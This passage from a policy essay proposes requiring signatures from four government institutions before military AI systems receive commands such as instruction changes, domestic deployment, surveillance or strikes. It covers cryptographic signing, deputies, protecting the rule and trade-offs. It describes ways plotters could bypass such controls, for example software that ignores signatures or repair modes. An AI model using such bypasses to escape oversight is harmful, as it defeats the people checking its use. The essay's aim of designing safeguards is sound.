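They also need time to respond. Suppose each institution has an 80% chance of reaching a decision within an hour and a 99% chance within two days. All four would decide within an hour 41% of the time, and within two days 96% of the time. The next table sorts four kinds of command by these two considerations, using rough guesses.

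| Command | How often it might arise | How long it can usually wait | Is a cross-branch rule workable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing a military model's instructions | A few times a year | Days or weeks | Yes |
| Permitting armed use inside the country | Less than once a year | Hours, sometimes less | Yes, if deputies are on call |
| Starting a surveillance programme | A few times a year | Weeks | Yes, but probably without the military |
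| Directing a single strike | Up to thousands a day in a war | Seconds to hours | No, except for rare planned strikes |

The case for requiring approval is strongest for changes to a military model's instructions, meaning the text or training that determines whose orders it follows and which ones it refuses. Deleting an instruction to refuse attacks on parliament could affect every vehicle that uses the model. If the institutions can't agree on a change, the old version keeps working, so deadlock usually does little harm.

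Requiring approval to use armed machines inside the country is harder, because a hostage crisis might leave only an hour to get it. But police officers and soldiers can respond while approval is pending, as long as the government still employs enough of them. The rule should also exclude unarmed work, such as searching for flood victims, so that approvers aren't called during every storm.

A surveillance programme can nearly always wait for approval. O'Keefe describes an AI system that combines data the government already holds, looks for crimes and recommends prosecutions. A president could use it to investigate his opponents and ignore his allies. The approvers could decide which data the system may use and who may search it, while judges continued to approve individual warrants. Requiring a general's approval for such a programme would add little and would give the armed forces a role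 in domestic spying. The law could therefore name different institutions for different commands.

For strikes, the institutions could approve limits for a whole campaign, such as the area, the dates, the kinds of target and the number of machines. Commanders would then choose targets within those limits. Directive 3000.09 already requires designers to make weapons that keep to the area and time their commanders intend, and that stop or prompt an operator for instructions if they cannot. It may be better to forbid some commands than to require approval for them. The Senate committee's bill, for example, would ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

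The law would have to count the machines already deployed as well as those in the new order. Otherwise, if it required approval for sending more than 50 armed vehicles into the capital, a president could send 40 today and 40 tomorrow without approval.

### One approval, step by step

Suppose gunmen have seized the parliament, and the president wants to send 60 autonomous vehicles and drones to free the hostages.

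His staff first write down the command, listing the machines, the software they run, the streets they may enter, the force they may use, the officer in charge and a time limit of six hours. A computer then turns the file into a short code called a hash, which changes if even one character of the file changes. Everyone signs the hash, so nobody can obtain signatures for 60 vehicles and then change the number to 600.

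All four institutions receive the request at the same time. Their staff check whether parliament is really under attack, preferably by asking people the president doesn't control, such as witnesses and the parliament's own security service. This takes expertise that governments often lack. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), congressional auditors found that the Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February. The auditors surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. A legislature or court starting with no technical staff would probably do worse.

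Each approver who agrees then signs with a secret key stored in a small device, like the chip in a bank card. Only the device can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. Approvers could also have a second PIN to enter under threat. It would appear to work but would send a refusal and an alarm.

Separate signatures are safer here than simple secret sharing because each signature is valid only for one particular command. In simple secret sharing, approvers combine their pieces to reconstruct one code, and anyone who copies that code can use it again.

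The vehicles check the signatures themselves before moving. They confirm that the signers are on the current list, that all four institutions have signed, that the hash matches the command, and that nobody has used the same approval before. If only a computer at headquarters did this, the general in charge there could bypass it. The permission expires after six hours, even for a vehicle that has lost radio contact.

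Finally, the system records the request, the signatures and any refusals, and each institution keeps its own copy. Forethought suggests comprehensive logs of government AI use, with software that reports suspicious behaviour to courts or legislative committees. A log could show within minutes that someone had tried to send the vehicles without approval, though it couldn't undo a coup.

### Who signs, and who replaces them

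A legislature normally decides by voting, so it would have to choose people to sign for it. It could elect three approvers for fixed terms, by a majority large enough that one party can't pick them all. American presidents can already limit notice of their most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders from both parties. Those leaders can't refuse an operation, but the arrangement suggests that a small group of legislators can handle secrets at short notice. In the United States, requiring a legislator's signature would probably be unlawful, so Congress would have to set its conditions in a law like those O'Keefe proposes.

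Senior judges could keep a rota of lower-court judges to act for the judiciary. The judge on duty would decide only whether the command meets the law's conditions, and wouldn't hear any later case about it. The executive's signature should come from someone other than the president, who made the request. That signature will still add little if the president can dismiss the signer at once.

Each institution should name its deputies in advance, list them in order and give them their own keys. The deputies shouldn't all work in the same place. If gunmen attack the parliament while all three legislative approvers are inside, a deputy elsewhere in the country can still sign. The US government takes a similar precaution by keeping one cabinet member away from the president's annual address to Congress.

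But a plotter could exploit deputies. If an honest judge refuses to sign, the president might have her detained, declare her absent and ask her deputy to sign instead. The judge's own institution should therefore decide whether she is absent, and a deputy acting alone should never be able to reverse her refusal.

### Protecting the rule itself

Requiring four signatures protects very little if one official can install software that ignores them. Changes to the list of approvers, their keys and the program that checks signatures should therefore need the same approvals as the commands themselves. So should any repair mode that lets engineers move the vehicles without permission, and any setting that marks a command as exempt. Otherwise a plotter would attack whichever of these had the weakest protection.

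This makes ordinary maintenance slower. If engineers discover that hackers can take control of the vehicles, they can't wait two days for a judge. O'Keefe suggests that Congress approve some changes in advance, such as better cybersecurity, while forbidding others, such as adapting a system to riskier uses. Engineers could likewise have permission to switch off a faulty feature or return to the last approved version. Any update that let the vehicles do something new would need all four signatures. Updates described as security fixes that also change something else would be harder to judge, so each institution would need people who can read the code.

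A government also has to be able to replace approvers after an election. If outgoing approvers had to authorize their successors, they could refuse and keep their power after leaving office. Keys that expire when a term ends would prevent this, but the government would have to appoint successors on time or face a deadlock. An institution's appointments would also need outside confirmation, because a captured court might otherwise replace the legislature's approvers.

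A president who controls the bases and has enough loyal engineers could still eventually seize the vehicles by replacing their computers. But that would take more people and time than giving an order, which gives others a better chance to notice and refuse.

### Four ways to adjust the rule

Governments could adjust the cross-branch rule in several ways to reduce deadlock or make collusion harder, but most of these changes reduce one problem and worsen the other.

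| Adjustment | Effect on collusion | Effect on deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Several approvers per institution, any of whom can sign | Easier, because a president can try each of them | Less likely, because colleagues cover absences |
| Signatures from three of the four institutions | Easier, because a president can avoid the most resistant one | Less likely, because no institution has a veto |
| A required signature from an opposition party | Harder when one party has captured the institutions | More likely when parties disagree |
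| Time-limited standing permissions | Easier while a permission lasts | Less likely in an emergency |

Having several approvers per institution needn't make collusion much easier if the president can't choose among them. Suppose the system puts the three judges in random order for each request, and only the first one available decides. If each approver has a 10% chance of being corrupt, as in the earlier illustration, the chance that all four deciding approvers are corrupt is about 0.01%, compared with 0.54% when any of the three can sign. The chance that every institution has an approver available stays at 96.8%.

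The drawback is that one honest but mistaken approver can now stop a command. If each approver wrongly refuses a legitimate command 5% of the time, all four approve it only 81% of the time. An appeal that lets the other two approvers in an institution together overrule the first would recover most of this loss. Legitimate commands would then pass 98% of the time when everyone is available, and the chance of a corrupt approval would rise only to about 1.4 in 10,000. These figures assume that colleagues make mistakes independently, so they would be worse if the same false report persuaded all three.

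Requiring approval from only three of the four institutions would be too weak for changing a model's instructions, since such changes can usually wait for the fourth. It makes more sense for a rescue, where the missing institution may be the one that needs rescuing. The law could allow three approvals only when the fourth institution can't respond, not when it has refused. But a plotter would then benefit from making the legislature unreachable, so a command approved this way should expire within hours and permit only a small force.

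Unlike the other adjustments, requiring an opposition signature protects against a party that controls all four institutions. The law would have to define who counts as the opposition, and a captured court could interfere with that decision. In 2020, Venezuela's Supreme Court replaced the leaders of several opposition parties. Letting opposition legislators elect their approver by secret ballot would help, provided the government hadn't already removed the real opposition from the legislature. Partisan refusals would remain a risk, so this adjustment suits domestic deployments better than wartime decisions.

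Standing permissions move the delay to a time when it does less harm. The four institutions could decide in peacetime that drones may defend a power station against other drones for the next 30 days, so nobody would need a signature during an attack. The Pentagon has used a similar idea for equipment approvals. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a September 2026 memo that directs officials to grant temporary approvals for counter-drone systems when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. The memo also requires a signed explanation for each refusal and directs commanders to consider the risk of delay.

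During those 30 days, however, one commander can use the drones without asking anyone again. A president could obtain the permission honestly and misuse it later, so its limits should make a coup impossible even for someone who follows them exactly. Permission to shoot down drones above a power station probably meets that test, but permission to "protect government buildings" in the capital doesn't, because a commander could surround parliament with the vehicles and claim to be guarding it.
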